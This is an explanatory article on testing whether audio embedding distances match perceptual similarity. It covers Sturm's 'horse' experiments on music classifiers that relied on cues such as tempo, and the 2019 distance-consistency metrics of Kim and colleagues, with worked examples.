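# Testing whether embedding distances track perceptual similarity when inputs are changed in controlled ways

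## What an embedding is and why its distances are tested

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input such as a music clip, a photograph or a sentence. A neural network usually produces this list, using a part called the encoder. Embeddings can also come from fixed formulas that need no training. One example is mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a hand-designed summary of the shape of a sound's spectrum. An encoder $E$ takes an input $x$ from the input space (all audio signals, say) and returns a vector $z = E(x)$ of $d$ numbers. The embedding space is the set of all such vectors. In current audio networks, $d$ is usually between about 500 and a few thousand.

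Embeddings are useful largely because vectors are easy to compare. Two recordings of a violin may differ in every sample of the waveform, yet a good encoder places them close together, so a program can use the distance between them to measure how alike they are. This assumes that inputs close together in the embedding space also seem similar to a listener, viewer or reader. That assumption can fail without anyone noticing, so researchers test it by changing inputs in known ways and checking whether the embeddings move accordingly.

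### Distances and neighbours

For two vectors $u$ and $v$, Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

$$d_E(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$$

Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors and depends only on the angle between them:

$$d_C(u,v)=1-\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).

Euclidean distance and cosine distance can disagree about which point is closest. Take a query at (1, 1) and two candidates, P at (3, 3) and Q at (1, 0). By Euclidean distance Q is closer, at 1 against 2.83 for P. By cosine distance P is closer, at 0 against 0.29 for Q, because P lies in the same direction as the query and Q is 45 degrees off. The disagreement disappears once a program divides every vector by its own length, because for vectors of length 1 the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. *The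 Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) lists this conversion among several in describing Faiss, a popular open-source library for searching large collections of vectors.

The nearest neighbour of a query is the stored vector closest to it. A program can also return the $k$ nearest vectors, or every vector within a fixed radius $\varepsilon$.

### Uses that rely on the distance itself

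To search a collection, a program embeds every item once, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the items whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Duplicate detection also uses embedding distance, counting any two uploads as copies if their embeddings lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

Douze and colleagues describe an "embedding contract" behind such systems. Whoever trains the encoder has to make its distances fit the task, and the search software has to find the nearest vectors accurately under the agreed distance. Benchmarks of search software test only the second requirement. Even exact nearest neighbours are useless if the encoder put the wrong items close together.

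In one study of music recommendation, the choice of encoder mattered only when embedding distances were used directly. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Pretrained Audio Representations Help Music Recommendation?*, ranked a catalogue of 4,996 tracks by cosine similarity to the average embedding of the tracks in a listener's history. The next track the listener played was in the top 50 in 2.8% of cases with Music2Vec, which was trained on music, 1.9% with Wav2Vec 2.0, which was trained on speech, and about 0.8% with random vectors. When the same vectors were used as the starting point for SASRec, a sequence model that keeps adjusting them as it learns from listening histories, both networks scored about 47% and random vectors about 46%, so training had nearly erased the differences between encoders.

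A trained network does not always give better raw distances. In *Comparative Analysis of Pretrained Audio Representations in Music Recommender Systems* (2024), nearest-neighbour recommendation had a hit rate of 0.009 with MusicFM, a pretrained music network, and 0.028 with MFCCs. A follow-up, *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems* (2026), reports scores roughly ten times higher for trained recommenders than for raw embeddings, and attributes the gap to raw embeddings likely containing little information about preference. These figures are weak evidence about similarity. People choose songs for reasons other than sound, so a perfect measure of how alike two tracks sound could still give poor recommendations.

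The same issue arises when an encoder trained for one task is applied to another, often with little further training. For example, a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the most common label among its nearest neighbours, so its accuracy depends on which items those are. *Are Nearby Neighbors Relatives?* (Kim, Urbano and colleagues, 2019) singles out transfer as a risk. An encoder may place a slightly degraded recording far from the original, even when people can barely tell them apart.

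### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Most evaluations of encoders report task performance, usually measured with a probe, which is a small, often linear classifier that takes the finished embeddings as input. To see what such a score leaves out, suppose a violin and a flute are each recorded on a phone and on a studio microphone, and two encoders each turn the four clips into two-dimensional vectors.

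| Clip | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Violin, phone | (1, 0.1) | (1, 5) |
| Violin, studio | (1, −0.1) | (1, −5) |
| Flute, phone | (−1, 0.1) | (−1, 5) |
| Flute, studio | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, −5) |

A classifier that uses only the sign of the first number identifies the instrument with 100% accuracy on either encoder. The encoders differ in which recording they place nearest to the phone recording of the violin. With encoder A, it is the studio recording of the violin, at distance 0.2, and the nearest flute is 2 away. With encoder B, it is the phone recording of the flute, at distance 2, and the other violin is 10 away. Cosine distance gives the same neighbours. Someone who used this recording to search encoder B's space for more violins would get other recordings from the same phone, whatever the instrument.

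The two results are compatible because a classifier can put all its weight on one coordinate, whereas a distance combines the differences in every coordinate, including irrelevant ones.

Recording devices leave traces of this kind. *Mobile Recording Device Recognition Based Cross-Scale and Multi-Level Representation Learning* (2024) describes a "machine fingerprint" in every digital recording, caused by small differences in hardware and software. The traces also survive encoding. In *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations* (2020), classifiers could predict the microphone from speaker embeddings, vectors meant to identify who is talking. They did so considerably better from x-vectors, a standard type, than from embeddings designed to separate the speaker from everything else. They could predict the room well from both types.

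Research on underwater sound offers a real case close to encoder B. In *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings*, Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen pretrained audio networks on recordings of ships. One of the best was BEATS, a general audio network. On ShipsEar, a five-class set of recordings from the Spanish coast, a linear probe on BEATS embeddings reached 74.0% accuracy, while the same kind of classifier reached 48.6% on plain spectrogram features.

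The distances followed ship type much less well. For each clip, Hummel and colleagues ranked all the others by cosine similarity and computed the chance that a clip of the same type ranks above a clip of another type, where 0.5 is guessing. BEATS scored 0.72, and the spectrogram features 0.71. When they instead counted clips from the same recording as matches, BEATS scored 0.93. The 0.72 may even overstate how well BEATS groups ship types, since clips from the query's own recording also count as the right type. Clustering gave a similar result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clusters matched ship types at 0.22 and individual recordings at 0.66. That gap is harder to interpret, because the clustering used 5 groups for ship types and 21 for recordings, and this kind of score tends to rise with the number of groups.

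To find out which features of the embedding the probe used, they set them to zero one at a time. Most of these changes made no difference to the probe's accuracy, but a few reduced it severely. So the probe seems to rely on a small part of the vector, much like the classifier in the constructed example, while the distance depends on the whole vector.

In the table above, each instrument appears on each device. The problem would be worse if the collector had recorded every violin on the phone and every flute in the studio. The device would then be a confounder, a factor tied to the labels by the way the data were collected. Phone hiss would be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the available data but has nothing to do with what the label means. An encoder that responded only to hiss would score 100% on the training clips and on any test clips from the same collection. Similar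 shortcuts exist in images. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that a standard image classifier places lizards near some plants and fruits because of shared texture, colour or background.

Hummel and colleagues tried to rule out spurious features by shuffling the ship-type labels across recordings and retraining the probe. Accuracy on ShipsEar fell from 74.0% to 44.6%, which they took as evidence that the probe had relied on real differences between ship types. The drop doesn't quite show this, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to spurious features as well as to the ships, so accuracy should fall whichever the probe had used. A more direct check is to change only the suspected feature.

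### Transformations and what should happen under them

A transformation is a controlled change of known kind and size, such as raising a clip's pitch by 25 cents (a quarter of a semitone), adding noise at a set level, or filtering a studio recording until it sounds like a phone recording. In the constructed example, suppose the filter makes the studio violin exactly match the phone violin. Under encoder A, the violin's embedding moves by 0.2 and stays far closer to the original than to any flute. Under encoder B, it moves by 10 and ends up five times closer to the phone flute than to the original. The classifier still labels every clip correctly with both encoders, so the difference between them shows up only in the distances.

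Two terms describe how an encoder can respond. It is invariant to a transformation $T$ if the embedding stays the same, $E(T(x)) = E(x)$. It is equivariant if the embedding changes in a regular, predictable way, which means that there is some transformation $T'$ of the embedding space such that

$$E(T(x)) = T'(E(x))$$

for every input $x$. If each semitone of pitch moved every embedding by the same step in the same direction, the encoder would be equivariant to pitch. (Formally invariance is the special case in which $T'$ does nothing, but people normally say "equivariant" when the embedding keeps some information about the change.) Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, treat invariance as a matter of degree, which they define through the distance $\|E(x) - E(T(x))\|$. They compared a range of image and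 speech networks and found that networks with similar task performance can differ substantially in both properties.

Kim and colleagues offer their test as a complement to task performance. It is based on two expectations, that an embedding should barely move when people cannot perceive a change to the input, and that it should move further when the change is larger. The second expectation is needed because an encoder that maps every input to the same vector would satisfy the first but fail the second.

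The second expectation is more debatable. An encoder for naming instruments can reasonably ignore a transposition that any listener would notice, because a violin playing higher is still a violin. Whether this is a fault depends on what the distances are used for. It probably is one if they are used to search for similar-sounding clips.

### Why the tests compare orders

To check these expectations, a tester has to compare embedding distances with a reference distance, which can come from a formula applied to the inputs or from people's judgments. One of the formulas that Kim and colleagues use for audio is dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences and adds up the differences between them, so the total depends on the length of the clips and the units of the features. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so an audio distance of 40 can't be compared directly with an embedding distance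 of 0.3. The tester can compare the order of the distances instead. If one clip is closer to the query than another in the input space, it should also be closer in the embedding space.

Comparing distances also avoids having to match the axes of the two spaces. The axes differ, and nobody can say which embedding dimension corresponds to which property of the sound. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes the difficulty of matching a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. *Representational geometry*, a later account of the same method, explains how to avoid this by computing the dissimilarities within each space separately and then correlating the two sets.

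The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$. It replaces each value by its rank and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. When there are no ties, this comes to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and values near 0 mean that the ranks do not rise or fall together. Say five clips lie at audio distances 12, 15, 20, 31 and 48 from a query, and at embedding distances 0.10, 0.35, 0.22, 0.41 and 0.90. Only the second and third have swapped places, so the squared differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Multiplying all the audio distances by a thousand, or squaring them, would leave the result at 0.9. Kim and colleagues use this correlation alongside counts of how many changed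 clips stay closest to their own originals.

Ranks suit nearest-neighbour search, which also depends only on order, but they discard the sizes of the distances. If the five embedding distances were 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504, in the right order, $\rho$ would be 1 even though the encoder hardly distinguishes the clips. A duplicate detector would accept all five or none at almost any radius.

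## Music classifiers that scored well by using irrelevant cues

Some years before Kim and colleagues tested distances, music researchers made controlled changes to recordings and checked which labels classifiers gave them, to find out why the classifiers scored well. Much of this work is by Bob Sturm, a researcher in music information retrieval, the field that builds software to search, label and recommend music.

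Sturm calls a system a "horse" if it appears to perform a human feat, such as recognising genre, but relies on irrelevant characteristics of the data. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. As Sturm explains in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, people tended to bow slightly as they asked a question and straighten up when Hans reached the right number, and he used these movements as signals to start and stop tapping. The ability vanished if Hans wore a blindfold or if nobody present knew the answer. Public demonstrations could not reveal that he depended on these signals, because they were always present.

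### What a high score leaves open

Genre classifiers usually beat chance by a wide margin. *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) points out that a system can do this by exploiting properties that the training and test recordings share only because of how someone assembled and split the dataset. Many papers took above-chance scores as evidence that their systems had learned something about genre, which assumes that luck is the only other explanation.

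GTZAN, long the most used public dataset for genre recognition, contains many irrelevant cues that a classifier could use. *The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013) catalogues its repeated excerpts, wrong labels and distorted recordings. All 100 of its pop excerpts come from four artists, 25 from each. A random split will almost certainly put all four in both the training and the test set, so a classifier could do well on pop by recognising the artists.

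Kereliuk and colleagues compared a random split of GTZAN with one that kept artists apart and left out faulty recordings. A classifier that used the hidden layers of one of their networks scored 81.2% on the random split and 49.0% on the stricter one, where chance is 10%. Much of the score on the random split therefore depended on something other than genre, though comparing splits can't identify what. A much simpler classifier, based on MFCCs and how often the waveform crosses zero, beat that network on the stricter split. On a second dataset, of Latin music, the networks did much better than the simpler classifier.

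Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, describe the problem using four types of validity from experimental science. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether an association exists at all. They trained several simple classifiers on ballroom dance music and got accuracies of 66% to 72%, against 12% to 16% for guessing strategies, with a negligible probability that guessing would do as well. That rules out luck. Whether the score measures recognition of rhythm is a matter of construct validity, and no significance test can settle it. (The other two types, internal and external validity, concern cause and effect and whether a result generalises.)

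### Driving the score up and down

Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, proposed changing the recordings in ways that should not matter. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Take a trained system with an excellent score on its test recordings.
2. Choose a kind of change that leaves the correct label alone. Sturm used slight random filters, which boost some frequencies a little and weaken others.
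3. To deflate the score, keep changing recordings that the system labels correctly until it gets them wrong. To inflate it, keep changing recordings that it labels wrongly until it gets them right.
4. Compute the score again.

Sturm tried this on three state-of-the-art systems, using three music datasets. According to Kereliuk and colleagues, minor filtering could make the score perfect or reduce it to chance. Sturm could also make each system apply every one of its labels to the same piece of music.

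If the score collapses while the music stays the same, the score must have depended on something besides the music. The filtering test doesn't establish Sturm's stronger conclusion, stated in the abstract, that the systems were not using musical knowledge. A classifier could respond to instruments and rhythm and still make mistakes when the balance of frequencies shifts, since that balance also helps a program tell instruments apart. The test does show that the score was a poor guide to how the system would do on recordings with slightly different sound.

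Sturm also had a program assemble random compositions. From these, a classifier with 82% accuracy on ten genres selected ten compositions per genre that it labelled with high confidence. People in a listening experiment could not recognise any of the genres. This result is harder to explain as fragility alone, because the classifier gave high-confidence labels to music that had little to do with them.

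### The dissection of a ballroom classifier

Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, examined a single deep network in much more detail. The recordings came from BALLROOM, a dataset of 698 half-minute excerpts from a ballroom dancing website. Sturm merged two kinds of waltz, which left seven labels. After training on 492 excerpts, the system labelled 190 of the other 206 correctly, or 92%, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

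For each ten-second segment of a recording, the system computes 13 MFCCs every 5 milliseconds, then compares this sequence with a copy of itself at 800 time shifts of up to 4 seconds. The difference is small at shifts where the sound repeats. Filtering and rescaling these differences gives a profile of 800 numbers that shows how strongly the segment repeats at each interval. A network converts the profile into a probability for each dance, and the recording gets the label that most of its segments receive. The profile retains little information about pitch or instruments, so the network must be using some kind of timing.

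BALLROOM's creators wanted systems to learn repetitive rhythmic patterns, but tempo also predicts the label because each dance has its own typical range. Sturm found that a nearest-neighbour classifier using only each recording's tempo got a large share of the labels right. It did about as well as the network once Sturm halved or doubled the tempo for certain dances. This second result somewhat overstates how well tempo alone works, because the adjustment depended on the dance, which a real system would have to infer.

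Sturm tested for this cue by stretching or compressing recordings in steps of 1%, without altering their pitch, until the label changed. Changes of at most 6% could lower the score to chance or raise it to 100%. An average increase of only 3.7 beats per minute changed the labels of the cha cha excerpts that the system had classified correctly, most of them to tango. Shifting the pitch by as much as 16% had little effect.

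This search looks for a change that makes the system fail on each recording, so it exaggerates how badly the system would do if someone sped up every recording by 3%. The pitch result is a weak control because the profile was built to ignore most pitch information. Other experiments in the paper avoid the problem because they don't choose a different change for each recording.

In one of them, Sturm generated 200 recordings of evenly spaced bursts of noise, at rates from 50 to 260 per minute. They all have the same trivial rhythm, yet the network confidently assigned them to different dances depending on the rate. For several dances, the rates that produced the label matched the tempo of that dance's training recordings, or half or double that tempo. Stressing every second, third or fourth burst made little difference. The network was no more likely to choose waltz when every third burst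 was stressed, although that is the basic pulse of a waltz.

Sturm also stretched whole groups of test recordings to the same narrow range of tempos. In the cases below, every recording in the group received the same label.

| Tempo after stretching (beats per minute) | Dances in the group | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 95–96.5 | Cha cha, rumba, tango | Rumba |
| 129–130.5 | Cha cha, jive, tango | Tango |
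| 139.7–143.7 | Cha cha, rumba | Waltz |
| 144.5–147.5 | Cha cha, jive | Samba |

Changing only the speed of the cha cha recordings in the test set therefore made the system label every one of them as a rumba, tango, waltz or samba. This is strong evidence that the system did not recognise cha cha by its rhythmic pattern.

Tempo is probably not the whole explanation, though. Sturm generated 6,020 random drum patterns with typical jive instruments at jive tempos. The network labelled 447 of them with maximum confidence, but only 128 of those as jive. It labelled another 122 as waltz and 79 as tango. Tempo could explain some of the waltz labels, because the competition tempo for Viennese waltz (174 to 180 beats per minute) overlaps with that for jive (168 to 176). It doesn't explain the tango labels, since tango is much slower. Sturm concludes that the network used some cue closely related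 to tempo, but doesn't claim to know exactly which.

Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen (2015), in *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, tested the same kind of system on Latin music and found that tempo changes of at most 6% again greatly hurt or helped its score. In that dataset, however, tempo does not appear to be a confounder. So the test can show that a system depends on exact timing even when no known flaw in the data explains why.

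Choosing systems by accuracy can also mean discarding the better one. Sturm imagines a system that recognises waltzes by their rhythm but guesses among the other six dances. Its average accuracy across the labels would be about 28.5%, so any developer would choose the network over it.

### Infrasound, tuning and adversarial noise

Sturm and Flexer cite a 2016 study in which Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues found that a genre classifier relied on infrasound, which is too low for humans to hear and so is probably the clearest case of an irrelevant cue. The infrasound seems to have come from the way the data were collected. In 2019 Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues proposed and tested a general method for detecting confounders in music experiments.

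Other cues are audible but easy to overlook, such as tuning frequency, the reference pitch to which musicians tune. Players usually set the note A to 440 Hz, but some orchestras use 443 Hz, about 12 cents higher. If all the rock in a collection were tuned to 440 Hz and all the classical music to 443 Hz, a network that resolves frequency finely enough could separate the two genres by tuning alone. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) shifted the pitch of recordings and measured how the accuracy of a genre classifier varied with the shift. They present the results as evidence of a potential dependency on tuning, which they regard as irrelevant to genre.

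Kereliuk and colleagues used a more aggressive method, borrowed from research on images. Their program, called an adversary, has full access to the network. It picks a label at random, computes which small changes to the recording would raise the probability of that label, applies them, and repeats up to 100 times. On GTZAN, this reduced the network's accuracy from 49% to chance. On average, the added sound had about 1/200 of the power of the music (a signal-to-noise ratio of 23 dB). A convolutional network trained on Latin music lost less accuracy, falling from 63% to 41%, although the changes were larger. Kereliuk and colleagues say that listeners can hear the changes, but that the distortion is minor and the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stay the same.

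These results show that the networks are fragile, but the tempo experiments are stronger evidence of a shortcut. One common explanation for adversarial examples is that an input has so many dimensions that tiny changes in each add up to a large effect on the output. That could also happen to a network that relied on instruments and harmony. Kereliuk and colleagues say they don't know whether their systems exploited irrelevant characteristics of the Latin dataset. They also tried training a network on adversarial examples, but this gave little or no protection against new ones.

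### Which changes are irrelevant?

These tests all depend on the tester knowing which changes don't affect the right answer. This is hard to dispute for infrasound but more open to objection for tempo, because dance competitions have official tempo ranges, such as 120 to 128 beats per minute for cha cha and 124 to 132 for tango. A system that sorts ballroom music by tempo has therefore arguably learned one of the relevant cues.

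Sturm replies that BALLROOM's creators meant it to test the recognition of rhythmic patterns, and that they designed their own rhythm features to be independent of tempo. The official tempo ranges determine which music a competition may use but do not define the styles, and several BALLROOM recordings fall outside them. Sturm also argues that the network would be little help to someone looking for music with a cha cha rhythm.

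This seems right as an argument against calling the system a rhythm recogniser, but it doesn't show that the system is bad at sorting ballroom music, where tempo may be a good cue. The small stretches are a fairer test than the larger ones in the table, because the official range for cha cha extends only about 3% either side of its middle. A cha cha at 140 beats per minute is far too fast for a competition, and a dance teacher might reasonably refuse to call it a cha cha.

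Tuning raises the same difficulty. Ensembles that play baroque music on period instruments often tune about a semitone (100 cents) lower than modern orchestras, so a low tuning is a clue to the repertoire. A shift of 12 cents is therefore safer to treat as irrelevant than a shift of 100.

In *On horses in MIR* (Sturm, 2014), a post to a conference discussion group, Sturm writes that calling a system a horse is not an insult, and that its usefulness depends entirely on what people need it for. A shop that only needs to file ballroom tracks under the right dance might be satisfied with the tempo-based system, as long as each dance is played at its usual speed.

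Some researchers argue that a system may reproduce the labels by any means. Kereliuk and colleagues object that this makes the idea of relevant knowledge circular, because that knowledge is meant to explain the system's high score, but the score is the only evidence for it. Accepting any means also makes comparisons hard to interpret, because two systems with the same accuracy may be solving different problems.

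In a reply to Sturm's post, Thibault Langlois mainly blamed the datasets and suggested training on one very large collection and testing on a separate one. This should expose classifiers that rely on cues found in only one collection, such as infrasound from a particular recording process. It would probably miss classifiers that rely on tempo. Researchers collected a larger version of BALLROOM from the same website a decade later, but the dances are likely to have kept their usual tempos.

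Another way to avoid arguing over which cues are relevant is to invent the classes. Sturm and Collins (2014), in *The Kiki-Bouba Challenge*, propose that music systems should first solve simple, well-defined problems using music composed by algorithms. The experimenter then knows what separates the classes, and therefore which changes should not affect the label. However, success on invented classes may be weak evidence of performance on real genres.

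### From labels to distances

These tests all measure a system's response by its label, which is a coarse measure. In the ballroom system, a half-minute recording has about 21 overlapping segments. If the system classifies 15 as tango and 6 as rumba, four tango segments could switch to rumba and the recording would still be labelled tango, by 11 to 10, but a fifth switch would change the label to rumba.

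An embedding can also move a long way without changing the label, as the filtered violin clip's did under encoder B in the earlier example. Conversely, if a classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate, a move of just 0.02, from 0.01 to −0.01 on that coordinate, changes the label.

The adversary experiment on GTZAN offers indirect evidence about embeddings. The adversary targeted the network's own output layer, but the labels came from a separate classifier trained on the network's hidden layers. That classifier's accuracy also fell to chance, so the hidden vectors must have moved far enough to cross its boundaries. This does not show whether a changed recording was still closer to its original than to other music. Kim and colleagues measured that directly in 2019 by comparing distances instead of labels.

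## How the 2019 distance-consistency test of music embeddings works

Following Sturm, Kim and colleagues changed recordings in ways that should not matter. For each changed clip, they checked whether the nearest unchanged clip was its original, in both the audio space and the embedding space, rather than relying on a classifier's label. Because nobody has to decide which label is correct, the same procedure works for networks trained on quite different tasks and for fixed formulas such as MFCCs.

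The test starts from three assumptions. The first two are the expectations described earlier, applied to both spaces. A changed clip should lie very close to its original if people can't hear the change, and further away if the change is more serious. The third assumption is that an encoder's training task and data affect how well it meets these expectations.

### The formulas

"Very close" needs a standard of comparison, because an embedding distance of 0.3 may be tiny for one encoder and huge for another. Kim and colleagues use the other clips as the standard. Take $n$ original clips as points in one of the two spaces. Write $p$ for one of them, $p_T$ for its version after transformation $T$, and $d$ for the distance in that space. In the embedding space, $p_T$ is the embedding of the changed recording, $E(T(x))$. The error function is

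$$\delta(p,T,d)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d(p_T,p)<d(p_T,q)\text{ for every other original } q\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The error is 0 if the changed clip is closer to its own original than to any other original, and 1 otherwise. It doesn't depend on the other changed clips. A tie counts as an error, so an encoder that gave every clip the same vector would have an error of 1 on every changed clip.

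Within-space consistency is the share of clips without an error:

$$C^{W}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\delta(p,T,d)$$

Scores from collections of different sizes are hard to compare, because adding originals can turn a changed clip's pass into a failure but never the reverse. An encoder that placed clips at random would score about 0.33 with 3 clips and 0.001 with 1,000.

This measure is only weakly related to how far a clip moves. A changed clip can move a long way and still pass if no other original is near it, or fail after a small move if the space around it is crowded. Kim and colleagues therefore test the second assumption by increasing the size of the change and measuring how the share of passes declines, rather than by judging each clip separately.

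Between-space agreement is the share of clips that get the same result in both spaces. With $\delta_{\text{audio}}(x)$ and $\delta_{\text{emb}}(x)$ for the errors of clip $x$ in the two spaces,

$$C^{B}_{acc}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left|\delta_{\text{audio}}(x)-\delta_{\text{emb}}(x)\right|$$

High agreement between the two spaces can be misleading. If a change is so severe that every clip fails in both spaces, the agreement is 1. If 90% of clips pass in each space and the failures are unrelated, the spaces would still agree on 82% of clips by chance. If every clip passes in the audio space, the agreement equals the embedding's within-space consistency and adds no information.

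Between-space rank correlation uses many more of the distances:

$$C^{B}_{\rho}=\rho\left(D_{\text{audio}},D_{\text{emb}}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation. $D_{\text{audio}}$ lists the audio distances from a changed clip to all the originals except its own, and $D_{\text{emb}}$ lists the embedding distances to the same originals in the same order. The correlation is high if originals closer to the changed clip in audio space also tend to be closer in embedding space.

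This is separate from whether each changed clip stays close to its original. If an encoder placed the originals at random but put each changed clip right beside its original, its within-space consistency would be perfect and its rank correlation would be near 0.

### A worked example

This example uses three originals, A, B and C, and their changed versions, A′, B′ and C′. Each cell lists the distances to A, B and C, in that order.

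| Changed clip | Audio space | Embedding space |
|---|---|---|
| A′ | 1, 4, 6 | 3, 2, 5 |
| B′ | 5, 2, 3 | 6, 1, 4 |
| C′ | 2, 1, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |

In the audio space, A′ is closest to A and B′ is closest to B, so both pass, but C′ is closest to B and fails. Within-space consistency is therefore 2/3. In the embedding space, only B′ passes, because A′ is closest to B and C′ is closest to A. Consistency there is 1/3, the expected result of random placement with three clips.

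B′ passes in both spaces and C′ fails in both, so the agreement is 2/3. Half of that agreement comes from the shared failure on C′, even though its nearest original is B in one space and A in the other.

For the rank correlation, leave out each clip's distance to its own original. Six distances remain in each space:

| | A′ to B | A′ to C | B′ to A | B′ to C | C′ to A | C′ to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
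| Audio | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Embedding | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Each row contains the numbers 1 to 6 once, so the distances are also their own ranks. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 12, and

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 12}{6\times 35}\approx 0.66$$

This example pools all six distances for illustration, and other choices give different results. The paper's formula defines the list of distances for a single clip, so a more literal reading is to compute one correlation per clip and average them. With only two distances per clip, each correlation must be 1 or −1. The correlation is 1 for A′ and B′ and −1 for C′, so the average is 0.33.

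The sentence introducing the formula suggests another version, because it refers to the distance between a changed clip and its original, which the formula omits. Correlating these distances in the audio space (1, 2 and 4) with those in the embedding space (3, 1 and 4) gives 0.5.

The choice could also matter with real music. A very unusual clip may be far from everything else in both spaces. Pooling then produces a positive correlation even if the order of the clip's neighbours is completely different in the two spaces, whereas a separate correlation for each clip would reveal the mismatch. *Increasing trust in complex machine learning systems* (Kim, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the study as a chapter, repeats the formula without explaining how to combine the clips. Anyone reproducing the published values can take the rule from the Python code that Kim and colleagues released.

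### Distances between recordings

The formulas use a distance between two recordings and a distance between two embeddings. For embeddings, Kim and colleagues use both Euclidean and cosine distance. For audio, they convert each recording to MFCCs and then apply one of two methods for comparing sequences.

To compute MFCCs, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and finds the spectrum of each one. It adds up the power in a series of frequency bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of each band's power and describes the resulting curve as a sum of cosine waves. In one common version, with $S_m$ as the power in band $m$ out of $M$, coefficient $k$ is

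$$c_k=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log(S_m)\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi k}{M}\left(m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

For $k=0$ the cosine is always 1, so $c_0$ reflects the overall level of the sound. $c_1$ is high if the low bands are stronger than the high ones, as in a muffled recording. Later coefficients capture finer detail in the shape of the spectrum. Kim and colleagues compute 25 coefficients and drop the first when they measure distance, which leaves 24 numbers per frame.

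Engineers designed MFCCs for speech, and researchers debated whether they suited music when one proposed using them for it in 2000. MFCCs mostly describe timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute on the same note. They contain much less information about which notes are playing, so the audio distances in this test mostly measure how much two clips differ in timbre over time.

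Kim and colleagues call these distances a potential proxy for perceptual distance. Human judgments are an alternative. For instance, the 2026 paper *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings* evaluates distances on triplets of music that people have annotated.

**Dynamic time warping** compares two sequences that may run at different speeds. Ratanamahatana and Keogh, in *Everything you know about Dynamic Time Warping is Wrong*, trace it to speech recognition, where the same word can be spoken quickly or slowly. Let $c(i,j)$ be the difference between frame $i$ of one clip and frame $j$ of the other. The program fills in a table of running totals:

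$$D(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The distance is the total for the last frame of both clips. The first two options inside the minimum let one frame match several frames of the other clip.

Suppose each frame is a single number and a clip is the sequence 1, 3, 2. At half speed, the clip becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2. Each original number can match both of its copies, so the distance between the two versions is 0. If every number in the original clip instead rises by 1, giving 2, 4, 3, the distance is 3.

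This method is designed to be insensitive to tempo, so a recording slowed to 30% of its original tempo can remain close to the original, even though any listener would notice the difference. The reference distance may therefore itself fail the second assumption when tempo changes.

Filling in the whole table takes time and memory that grow with the square of the clip length. Kim and colleagues instead use Salvador and Chan's faster approximation from *FastDTW*, which takes time and memory proportional to the length. It aligns coarse versions of the two sequences first, then refines the alignment at higher resolution. If it misses the best alignment, the computed distance is too large.

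**SiMPle**, short for similarity matrix profile, comes from the 2016 paper *SiMPle* by Silva, Yeh and colleagues. For each short stretch of one clip, it finds the most similar stretch anywhere in the other clip and records the distance between them, so the two clips don't have to follow the same order. The list of these distances, called a profile, takes far less memory than a table of distances between every possible pair of stretches.

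Kim and colleagues use the median of the profile as the distance between the clips. If the best-match distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 5, the median is 0.3, so the one stretch with no good match, at 5, has no effect. Two clips that contain the same phrases in a different order are close by SiMPle but usually not by dynamic time warping.

### Changes to the recordings

Kim and colleagues apply five kinds of change, each over a range from barely noticeable to severe.

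| Change | Range | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 12 semitones down to 12 semitones up | 25 cents up or down |
| Tempo | 30% to 150% of the original | 2% slower or faster |
| Pink noise | Signal-to-noise ratio from 30 dB to −15 dB | 30 dB |
| Noise recorded in a bar | Signal-to-noise ratio from 30 dB to −15 dB | 30 dB |
| MP3 compression | Plotted from 320 to 8 kb/s | 192 kb/s |

For most of these, the settings are closer together near the original, where the effect should be small. Pitch, for example, changes in steps of 25 cents at first and in whole tones beyond one semitone. Pitch and tempo are useful to vary because music embeddings can be organised around them. *On the Effect of Data-Augmentation on Local Embedding Properties* (McCallum, Davies and colleagues, 2024) later found that key and tempo help determine which pieces of music are embedded near each other.

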